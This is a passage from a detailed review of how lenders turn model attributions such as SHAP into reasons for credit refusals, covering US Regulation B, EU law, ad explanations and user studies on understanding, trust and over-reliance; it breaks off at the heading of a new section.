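The framework, like McBurnett and colleagues, rejects proxy models for explaining refusals. Lenders increasingly use Shapley values, often calculating them for XGBoost models with a version of TreeSHAP that uses marginal averaging. Those with neural networks tend to use integrated gradients, and some lenders have begun using Owen values to deal with correlated features. Many compare a refused applicant with approved ones instead of using the software's default reference group, while others use all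 applicants or the highest score the model can give. FinRegLab still cites the 2023 study as evidence that only some tools reliably identify important features.

Most banks that group features reportedly score each feature separately first. Each feature belongs to only one reason, with very rare exceptions. In the framework's example, the lender adds up the scores of the features in a group. FinRegLab acknowledges that careless grouping can obscure how a model works.

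In the 2023 study, Blattner and colleagues took the four drivers each tool had already chosen and sorted them into categories, so the other 648 features had no influence on the result. A bank that instead adds up all the scores in each category before choosing the top four can pick up effects spread over many features, as with the invented applicant's card balances. Its tools might therefore agree more closely than those in the study did. To check whether its category totals are also more faithful, the bank could improve all the features in a leading category together, in realistic combinations, and measure how many refusals this reverses.

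## Reasons required by law and given by deployed services

The banks that FinRegLab describes turn scores into reasons because US law requires lenders to explain refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains this requirement and also bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes an early statement of the law's purpose. Having to explain their decisions should make lenders less inclined to discriminate, and the explanations should show refused applicants where their credit record falls short. A plausible but inaccurate reason achieves neither aim, since it can hide discrimination and lead an applicant to work on the wrong part of her record.

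### What a US lender has to state

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing and must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. Businesses with yearly revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they request them in writing. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give their reasons orally.

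The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If the invented applicant's lender wrote "Your estimated risk was 43% and our limit is 20%", the statement would be exact but would only restate the decision.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, and it must name the real factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car. Under these rules, faithfulness therefore matters more than plausibility. But the commentary includes no test of accuracy, and the drivers that LIME picked in FinRegLab's 2023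 study were little better than a random choice, so a lender could use such a tool in good faith and send inaccurate letters for years.

Accurate attributions can also be the wrong reasons to report, because many lenders combine a scoring model with a review by an employee. If the model passes an application but the employee refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the model scored some of the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band and the employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages, and the CFPB still advises giving no more than four in total.

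Some lenders automatically refuse anyone with a particular mark on their record, such as a bankruptcy, and must then give that mark as the reason. This requirement would settle the earlier example of an applicant whose bankruptcy was enough for a refusal but whose late payments also had a small positive Shapley value. It is less clear which reasons the lender must give if a model learned the refusal rule from past data. The lender might then treat the refusal as an ordinary scored decision and list the late payments as well.

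### Four reasons and two comparison groups

The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons. Its commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but cites no evidence for this. Following the advice can conflict with the ban on leaving out a principal reason. The attributions that count against the invented applicant fall gradually from +0.60 to +0.20, so the scores give no clear cutoff for principal reasons. A lender that names only the four largest features leaves out her cards, but it could include them as a fifth reason.

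The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender to select reasons from a credit scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. In the earlier example, the applicant's main reason is late payments under the first comparison and the age of her oldest account under the second. The CFPB's sample letter for scored applications describes the reasons as areas where the applicant did badly "compared with other applicants", but does not specify which applicants.

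Both methods identify only shortfalls, so a lender that followed them would never report a factor on which the applicant did better than average. Two of the tools in FinRegLab's study ranked factors by absolute SHAP value, which doesn't rule out reporting such a factor.

The two methods suit a scorecard, where every factor has its own points. In a model that adds up separate effects, a marginal Shapley value is the factor's points minus the average points in the comparison group, so SHAP gives the same ranking as the official method. The commentary also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but a lender using gradient-boosted trees has no such results to compare with, because factors in a model with interactions don't have separate points. The lender can show that its method agrees with the official one on simple models and argue that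 the extension to complex models is reasonable, but the choice between marginal and conditional averaging, for example, remains open.

A refused applicant may also get a second list, of the key factors that lowered their credit score. If the lender used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four of these factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The Act defines key factors as listed in order of importance, while the commentary on Regulation B has no rule about the order of reasons. The CFPB warns that the key factors don't count as the reasons for the refusal. One letter could contain four reasons from the lender's model and five factors from the bureau's. The two models may use different data, so the lists can differ even if both are right, and a reader could easily mistake the second for an explanation of the refusal.

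### Why a reason needs no direction

Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt an applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who sees the factor in a refusal letter can infer that it counted against her, but not always whether her value was too high or too low. Most people would guess correctly for length of residence. "Number of credit cards" is much harder, because a lender might worry about an applicant with ten cards or one with none.

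There is a good argument for the shorter wording when the reasons come from attributions. "Too short a period of residence" suggests that a longer stay would help, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores can't guarantee that kind of inference. By leaving out the direction, the lender avoids a claim it may be unable to support.

But leaving out the direction works against the aim of teaching applicants about their credit. The early statement of the law's purpose gave "short residence in the area" as an example of a useful reason, and the word "short" gives the direction. The commentary does not prevent a lender from rerunning its model with a longer residence and stating the direction if the estimated risk falls.

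### Reasons that are close but wrong

Lenders can choose reasons from a checklist instead of writing their own. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002 — Sample Notification Forms* includes one with 23 reasons and a box marked "other". The listed reasons cover most of what counted against the invented applicant, but not her cards.

| What counted against her | Closest entry on the checklist | Fit |
|---|---|---|
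| Card balances | Excessive obligations in relation to income | Poor, since the entry concerns debt relative to income |
| Age of oldest account | Limited credit experience | Fairly good |
| Income against loan size | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested | Good |
| Late payments | Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others | Good |
| Recent credit applications | Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report | Good, but without a direction |

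If the lender ranks categories by signed sum, the category with no suitable entry on the form comes first. Ticking "excessive obligations in relation to income" would break the rules, even though it sounds reasonable, because the CFPB states in the appendix that a lender can't comply by ticking the closest entry when that entry isn't the factor it used. The lender has to add a reason to the form or explain the real one under "other".

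The appendix also has an example that bears on grouping. A lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". A lender that considers both kinds as distinct factors should treat them separately and disclose them as appropriate.

Taken literally, this would rule out many of the categories that services use. Upstart's "Recent Inquiries" combines three features, and a lender with 652 features could hardly treat each as a distinct factor. It is more sensible to treat three ways of counting the same inquiries as one factor. The invented applicant's account history is harder, because one of its two features counted for the applicant and the other against. The bank-references example seems to favour naming the oldest account.

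In September 2023 the CFPB applied these principles to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, which it has since withdrawn. The CFPB wrote that if an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it affects future earnings. The model used her profession, and the link to income is the lender's interpretation.

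Its other example concerned a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods. In a similar case filed in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

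By the same standard, a category such as "credit cards", one of the four broad groups in FinRegLab's study, would almost certainly be too vague. The CFPB added that using a factor like shopping habits might itself be illegal discrimination, even if the lender disclosed it accurately.

The difference between a right and a wrong reason can be small. In the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), the American Bankers Association, a trade group, answered a bank's question about a mortgage applicant who was not a permanent US resident. The applicant had a strong credit score, a stable job and a consistent income, but the bank doubted that the income would continue. The association advised the bank not to give "insufficient income" as the reason, because the current income was sufficient, and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead.

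The two reasons call for different responses. Someone told that their income is insufficient might ask for a smaller loan, which would not address the bank's doubt. A service that groups features by meaning could easily confuse the two reasons, since it would probably put both the amount and the stability of an applicant's income in a category called "income". If that category ranked first, a standard phrase such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would be wrong for every applicant whose score came mainly from the features about stability.

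The association also advised against giving "immigration status" as the reason. It argued that the bank's concern was whether the income would continue, and that the applicant might otherwise suspect unlawful discrimination. This argument is less convincing. The bank seems to have had doubts because the applicant couldn't establish legal residency or work authorisation. If the letter mentions only the stability of income, an applicant with a stable job won't know which document is missing.

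The advice is also hard to reconcile with the CFPB's example about profession, where the lender had to name the fact it used, not what it inferred from it. A human underwriter may have considered whether the income would last, with immigration status as part of the evidence, but a model that takes immigration status as an input can produce a score without forming any such judgement. A lender that explained the model's decision as a doubt about future income would be adding a reason that the attributions don't contain.

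### What the CFPB withdrew, and what still applies

The 2023 circular built on Circular 2022-03, from May 2022. In the earlier circular, the CFPB wrote that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). On this view, not understanding a model is no excuse, and a lender that can't explain its model has to change it.

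The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents in all. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the agency's head, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

The withdrawal did not remove any duty from lenders, because the circulars were policy statements that created no legal requirements. The 2023 circular took its main points from the regulation, the commentary and the notes to the sample forms. Those texts already required accuracy, warned about ticking the closest entry, and required lenders to disclose factors that seem unrelated to credit, with no exception for machine learning.

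Lenders and applicants did lose the worked examples. The commentary still has its example about the age of a car, and the notes to the sample forms still have the one about bank references, but neither text covers shopping data or a profession that stands in for future income. A lender that reports "purchasing history" can now argue more easily that this is specific enough. State attorneys general and banking regulators can also enforce the same law as the CFPB, and they may still find the reasoning in the circulars persuasive.

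The CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary doesn't mention any change to § 1002.9. The CFPB's online commentary on adverse action notices still had its earlier wording in August, but the agency had not yet published its updated version of the regulation.

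The rule may still affect how useful the letters are as evidence. Suppose many refused applicants receive the same reason, and it concerns a feature closely correlated with national origin. Before the change, the letters could have helped support a claim based on the feature's effect alone. Under the new rule, a claim would need further evidence, such as evidence of intent.

On 1 May the CFPB issued another rule, which removes the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Researchers might have used those reasons to study how often lenders give each one and whether this changes when a lender adopts a new model.

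### Explanations under European law

The European Union's main rules on automated decisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers many services besides lending. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the relevant parts. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, they can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

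A right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, and not among these safeguards in the articles. Legal scholars have long debated whether that right is binding. State and colleagues think people need some explanation to contest a decision. This seems right, because an applicant who doesn't know that a wrongly recorded late payment counted against her would struggle to challenge it.

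An advisory group of European data-protection authorities also went further than the US commentary, recommending that organisations tell people which categories of data they use, why those categories are relevant, how they build a profile and how they use it in a decision. The reason "length of residence" would give only part of this information.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions, and the Court held that this entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula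 nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because they would not be concise and understandable.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. A plain list of SHAP values would not provide this information, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company could get it by running its model on altered data, which is also how it could find the direction of a reason in a US letter. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court concerned, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

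Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds an explicit right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act gives no method for deciding which elements are the main ones, which leaves a question similar to the one raised by "principal reasons" in US law.

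State and colleagues asked legal experts whether the outputs of explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. Their fictional bank used a random forest, trained on real credit data from southern Germany, to refuse anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or more. The experts, acting as the bank's legal consultants, answered a questionnaire about explanations meant for an average customer. The explanations came from SHAP, DiCE and LORE. DiCE gives several counterfactuals for one decision, and LORE gives a rule that led to the decision and another that would have reversed it.

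The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied. The experts considered an explanation more compliant if it would help the customer exercise her rights. This view is closer to the Court's approach than to the US commentary, which concentrates on whether the lender names the right factors.

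The study had only nine valid questionnaires and six follow-up interviews. State and colleagues also assumed that the explanations were true to the model, so the experts judged whether a correct explanation would be good enough. They gave their views before the Court's judgment, which might have made some of them more favourable to counterfactuals. Even so, the result is a warning to companies that hope to comply by passing on a tool's output, because a bank's customers will probably find a SHAP chart even harder to understand than legal professionals did.

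### Why am I seeing this ad?

Online platforms also give short reasons. Facebook lets users ask why they are seeing an advertisement. Andreou and colleagues (2018) audited its answers by aiming their own ads at volunteers who had installed a browser extension that collected the explanations. Because they had chosen the targeting criteria, they could check whether each explanation was accurate, which a refused loan applicant can't do.

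The explanations were often incomplete. When an ad used several targeting attributes, Facebook disclosed at most one of them besides basic details such as age and location. If several attributes were of the same kind, it tended to show the one most common among users. For example, if an advertiser targeted people interested in both a rare illness and music, the explanation would mention music. Advertisers could therefore hide sensitive targeting by adding an attribute that nearly everyone has.

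This way of choosing is almost the reverse of how people explain things to each other. Miller found that people prefer abnormal causes and take common conditions for granted, so they would expect the explanation to mention the illness, not the music. Some of Facebook's explanations were also misleading because they suggested criteria the advertiser had never chosen. A US lender that selected its reasons like this would clearly violate Regulation B, since it would omit principal reasons and include factors it hadn't used.

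The advertiser's criteria only partly determine who sees an ad, because Facebook's own models choose among the people who meet them. In February 2023 its parent company, Meta, announced that the explanations would also summarise, by topic, how a user's activity on and off its services may inform those models. These topics have the same weakness as the categories used for credit features. A user who reads that her activity related to sport influenced an ad can't tell whether that was a post she liked or a website she visited, or how much either mattered.

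Andreou and colleagues' method can't check these summaries, because an outside researcher who places an ad knows its targeting criteria but not what the platform's models relied on. Researchers could instead set up pairs of accounts that differ in a single activity and see whether the ads and the stated topics change together. That would test whether a topic depends on the activity it is supposed to describe, but it would take many accounts to separate the effect from ordinary variation in which ads people see.

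## Experiments on what people understand and do

An accurate reason is only useful if its reader draws the right conclusion from it, but researchers seldom test whether readers do. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a paper which found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validate explainability with humans. According to *ContextualSHAP* (2025), there is also no standard measure of how well end users understand an explanation. In some experiments, researchers ask people how well they think they understand a model. In others, they test whether people predict its outputs correctly, trust it, or notice its mistakes. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

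### How well people think they understand

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things such as bicycles or tides. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and it usually shrinks when people have to explain how the thing works. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP explanations. The participants played private lenders on a loan platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with each borrower's default risk, as estimated by a random forest with seven features. Coloured shading showed how much each entry had raised or lowered the estimate.

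One group was 107 crowd workers, nearly all with a university degree and most without practical knowledge of AI. They rated their own understanding five times on a scale from 1 to 7.

| When they gave the rating | Average |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its outputs | 4.63 |
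| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

The SHAP explanations made participants slightly more confident, but seeing their test results left them less confident than before they read any explanations. The average rating fell by 1.11 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, between the second rating and the last, and 72% of participants lowered their rating. The lower ratings were justified, because participants had correctly answered an average of only 2.66 of the eight test questions, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

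The other group was 40 people from a university mailing list, who took part while a moderator watched over video. They spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes for the crowd workers. Their confidence began to fall earlier, when they had to explain the model in writing. It dropped from 4.60 to 3.95 at that point and ended at 3.73. They still got only 2.85 questions right on average.

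Nobody took the test without having seen the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether they helped. The questions were also about the model's behaviour in general, which is harder to infer from single cases than the reasons for one decision. Worryingly, taking the test didn't reduce the crowd workers' confidence. It fell only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong, and a refused applicant gets no such feedback on how well she has understood her letter.

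In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 20 people answered questions about LIME and SHAP charts for two cases. Fifteen found the second case easier, but none of those 15 answered its questions correctly.

Self-ratings can also miss a real improvement. In *Better Together?* (2024), most of the novices rated their understanding the same before and after reading explanations, but when they talked about it, they said it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they were judging themselves by a higher standard. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for tests, which is a problem for studies like Rossberg and colleagues' that only ask people which explanation they understand better.

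### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter test is to have people predict the model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, people use explanations to predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output after a change to the input. The second version is closer to the position of a loan applicant who wonders whether she would have been approved if she had paid off her credit card. Researchers have also started using language models in place of human readers, but according to the paper's title, these models can bypass the explanations.

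In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both versions with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They were neither specialists nor typical bank customers. One neural network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. The network got half of the test cases wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by guessing the right answer.

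On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 20.1. On the film reviews it raised accuracy by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Anchors raised accuracy by 5.0 and 1.7 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The only other clear improvement came from a method that compares each case with a typical example. It raised accuracy on counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points.

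This is modest evidence for LIME. Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons, and about one would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also point out that practice could explain some of the improvement when everyone sees the cases first without explanations and then with them. Practice probably contributed little here, since other methods tested in the same order produced hardly any gain.

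One film review shows how a short list of scores can fail. The network had rated the review positive, and LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. Such small weights suggested that changing these words wouldn't reverse the prediction, but it became negative when Hase and Bansal replaced three of them. Across all the methods, participants predicted the change in only 7 of 13 responses. A refusal letter can have the same weakness when its reasons account for little of the result.

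Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings didn't predict whether participants answered correctly. For the census data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,150 crowd workers and six kinds of heat map. Each person learned about an image classifier from 15 pictures, with or without heat maps, then predicted its output for 21 new pictures. The new pictures had no heat maps, so people couldn't read the answer from them. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds.

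| Task | No heat maps | Method with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 85% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% (plain gradient) |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow, and the heat maps made this fairly easy to discover. Three of the six methods produced a statistically significant improvement on that task, three did so for the leaves and none for the foxes. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly with both huskies and leaves. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will help on another.

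Colin and colleagues also scored the methods on a deletion test of faithfulness. The scores didn't predict which methods would help people, and the methods that scored best tended to help slightly less. A developer therefore can't use the test to choose an explanation for customers. The result doesn't show that faithful explanations are bad for readers, because the deletion test is an unreliable measure of faithfulness.

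Their explanation for the failure with foxes is that a heat map shows which parts of a picture the classifier used but not what it detected there. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know which ear shape the classifier associates with which species. The highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox pictures, which supports this explanation, but there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could be responsible. Similarly, a letter that gives only "number of credit cards" as a reason doesn't show whether the number was too high or too low.

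*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports mixed results. Feature importance and counterfactuals both improved people's tested understanding in some experiments. In another, people predicted the outputs of a black-box model without explanations better than those of a readable model with SHAP values.

### Trust without information

In a well-known social psychology experiment, people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier more often if the stranger gave a reason, even the empty reason "because I have to make copies". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with an app that recommended meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty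 ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations were nearly as good as the real ones at producing trust, and slightly better at making people feel they understood. The groups were very small, and Eiband and colleagues report no significance tests. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap in trust between two people and nine, but it could well explain the gap in salad choices. The participants were also choosing lunch, and people may read explanations more carefully when the decision concerns a loan.

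Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found the opposite effect on behaviour. Their participants had to tell winning from losing songs in the Eurovision Song Contest with advice from an AI. Fewer people followed the advice when it came with a plausible-sounding but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none. Participants tended to stick to their own intuition. The difference may be because people have opinions about songs, and a specific but false explanation, unlike an empty one, gives them something to disagree with.

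Implausible explanations can also lower trust in a system that deserves it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense, even though they had seen how accurate it was. A company that wants its customers' trust therefore has an incentive to choose explanations that sound sensible, whether or not they are faithful.

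Specialists can be misled too. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then produced a set of rules that imitated the model's outputs but mentioned neither, using features such as previous time in jail instead. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw these rules than if they saw the model itself. If that figure is a ratio of two percentages, at most about 10% of those who saw the model itself trusted it.

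The experts' trust sensibly depended on whether race and gender appeared in the rules they saw. But leaving out those two features was enough to change their minds about a model that used both. The rules described the whole model, whereas a refusal letter concerns one decision. A short list of reasons can still have the same effect, because it also leaves features out.

People with technical training also struggle to interpret explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a second interpretability tool, then surveyed another 197. Few could correctly describe what the tools' charts showed. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary of the study, data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts at face value and didn't use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* attributes this partly to the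 use of charts, which leave the interpretation to the user.

### Following the model and noticing its mistakes

People rely too much on a model if they follow it when it is wrong. An explanation could reduce this over-reliance by exposing the mistake, or increase it by making the wrong answer more convincing.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 lay crowd workers in the United States, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments, facts about them and predictions. Some participants had a model that used two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one that used eight, and the formula was either visible or hidden.

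In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's output. The published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations in people's average error. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. But understanding the two-feature model didn't make people follow it any more closely than they followed the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, they would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model.

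The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula, including that figure, corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which repeated the first with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

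In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and tested this in a fourth experiment. Without a warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the prediction less than those who didn't, by about 0.35 standard deviations. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

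The effects are small to moderate, but the main one appeared in three separate experiments, and the researchers had published their hypotheses in advance. The results matter most for employees who review a model's decisions. A loan officer who sees four reasons next to a score may check those and overlook something odd elsewhere in the file. Asking her to form her own view before she sees the score would be an easy precaution, although the experiments tested lay people on apartment prices rather than professionals on credit decisions.

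Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either would alone. They chose tasks on which the two were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law-school entrance test. Help from the AI improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

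Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from it. In five studies, 731 participants tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking the AI's route took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to read helped less. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

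This account fits the other results fairly well. Anyone can see whether a proposed route runs through a wall, but a list of words with scores doesn't make it much easier to check whether a review is positive. Reasons for a credit decision fall in between. An applicant can't check whether late payments had the third-largest attribution, because she has no access to the model. But she can check whether the late payments are hers, especially if the letter gives details ("three late payments since March"), and she has a strong incentive to check.

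### Few reasons or many

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people understood a model with two features better than one with eight. This is better evidence for building simpler models than for shortening the explanations of complex ones. The two-feature formula described its model completely, whereas a letter with four reasons only partly describes a model that may use hundreds of features.

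Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They showed 796 crowd workers bar charts explaining pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model in each pair would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the first was always more accurate. Each person judged ten pairs, and the charts showed from 1 to 19 features. Some people saw SHAP scores, some saw the coefficients of one of two simple models, and a control group saw random numbers.

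Dinu and colleagues found no detectable effect of the number of features. They estimate that it changed the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). If this is the effect of each additional feature, as their regression formula suggests, the interval doesn't rule out a substantial effect, because going from one feature to 19 could change someone's chance of being right from 50% to anything between 37% and 75%.

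People also learned little from the explanations at any length. With 19 numeric features, people chose the better model 53% of the time when they saw SHAP scores and 50% when they saw random numbers. In a version with eight extra features, the figures were 70% and 60%. The random numbers contained no information, so people probably reached 60% by choosing the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the better one in six of the ten pairs. If explanations are barely useful for a task, varying their length can't make much difference. Picking the better of two models is also a developer's task, so it doesn't test whether an explanation tells a refused applicant what they want to know.

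Hase and Bansal provide some indirect evidence that more explanation isn't always better. One of their five methods combined LIME, anchors and two other explanations of the same prediction. On the census data, it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 11.3 for LIME alone, although people rated it almost as highly (5.1 against 5.4 out of 7). The margins of error are wide enough that the two methods could be equally good. In Kulesza and colleagues' experiment with the music recommender, by contrast, more complete explanations gave users a better understanding of the system.

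These experiments don't support any particular number of reasons, including four. They also don't compare reasons made from categories with reasons made from single features. The closest evidence is CafGa's small study, in which experts preferred groups of words that people had chosen.

Some researchers deliberately leave things out of an explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites an experiment on using partial explanations to make people think for themselves and so reduce over-reliance. A refusal letter also gives a partial explanation, but it does not prompt the applicant to think about what is missing.

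### Acting on a reason

Readers may treat a reason as advice even when it was only meant to describe the decision. Preliminary results in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) suggest that Shapley explanations encourage this. People who read them thought they knew enough to change a feature and get the outcome they wanted, but they couldn't predict what the model would do after the change, because the explanations contained no information about other values of the feature. Only counterfactuals and a fully transparent explanation significantly improved people's ability to act.

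Counterfactuals didn't significantly improve understanding, whereas Shapley explanations did. According to the paper, a company could also use counterfactuals to manipulate people by withholding information and diverting their attention. A letter could combine the two types by giving the main reasons and then, separately, one change that would have led to approval.

Contesting a decision may require less understanding. State and colleagues consulted legal experts about a fictional bank, and the experts had a low opinion of its SHAP charts. One called them "somewhat useful", another "uninformative", and a third found them too difficult. Two thought the charts could mislead people. But the experts considered them partly suitable for contesting a refusal, because customers would at least know where to ask further questions. One pointed out that customers can contest a decision even if they don't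 understand the explanation.

Those experts judged on behalf of customers, and Chromik and colleagues' participants played lenders, so neither study shows what a refused applicant would understand from an adverse action notice. A direct test could use the invented applicant's case. One group of readers would get a letter listing her four largest single features, a second group her four largest categories, and a third all eight features. Everyone would then answer the same questions, such as whether she would have got the loan with a lower card balance, or whether opening another account would have helped. Researchers could run the model to find the correct answers, and ask readers how confident they were before telling them the results.

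## Explanations written by language models from attributions

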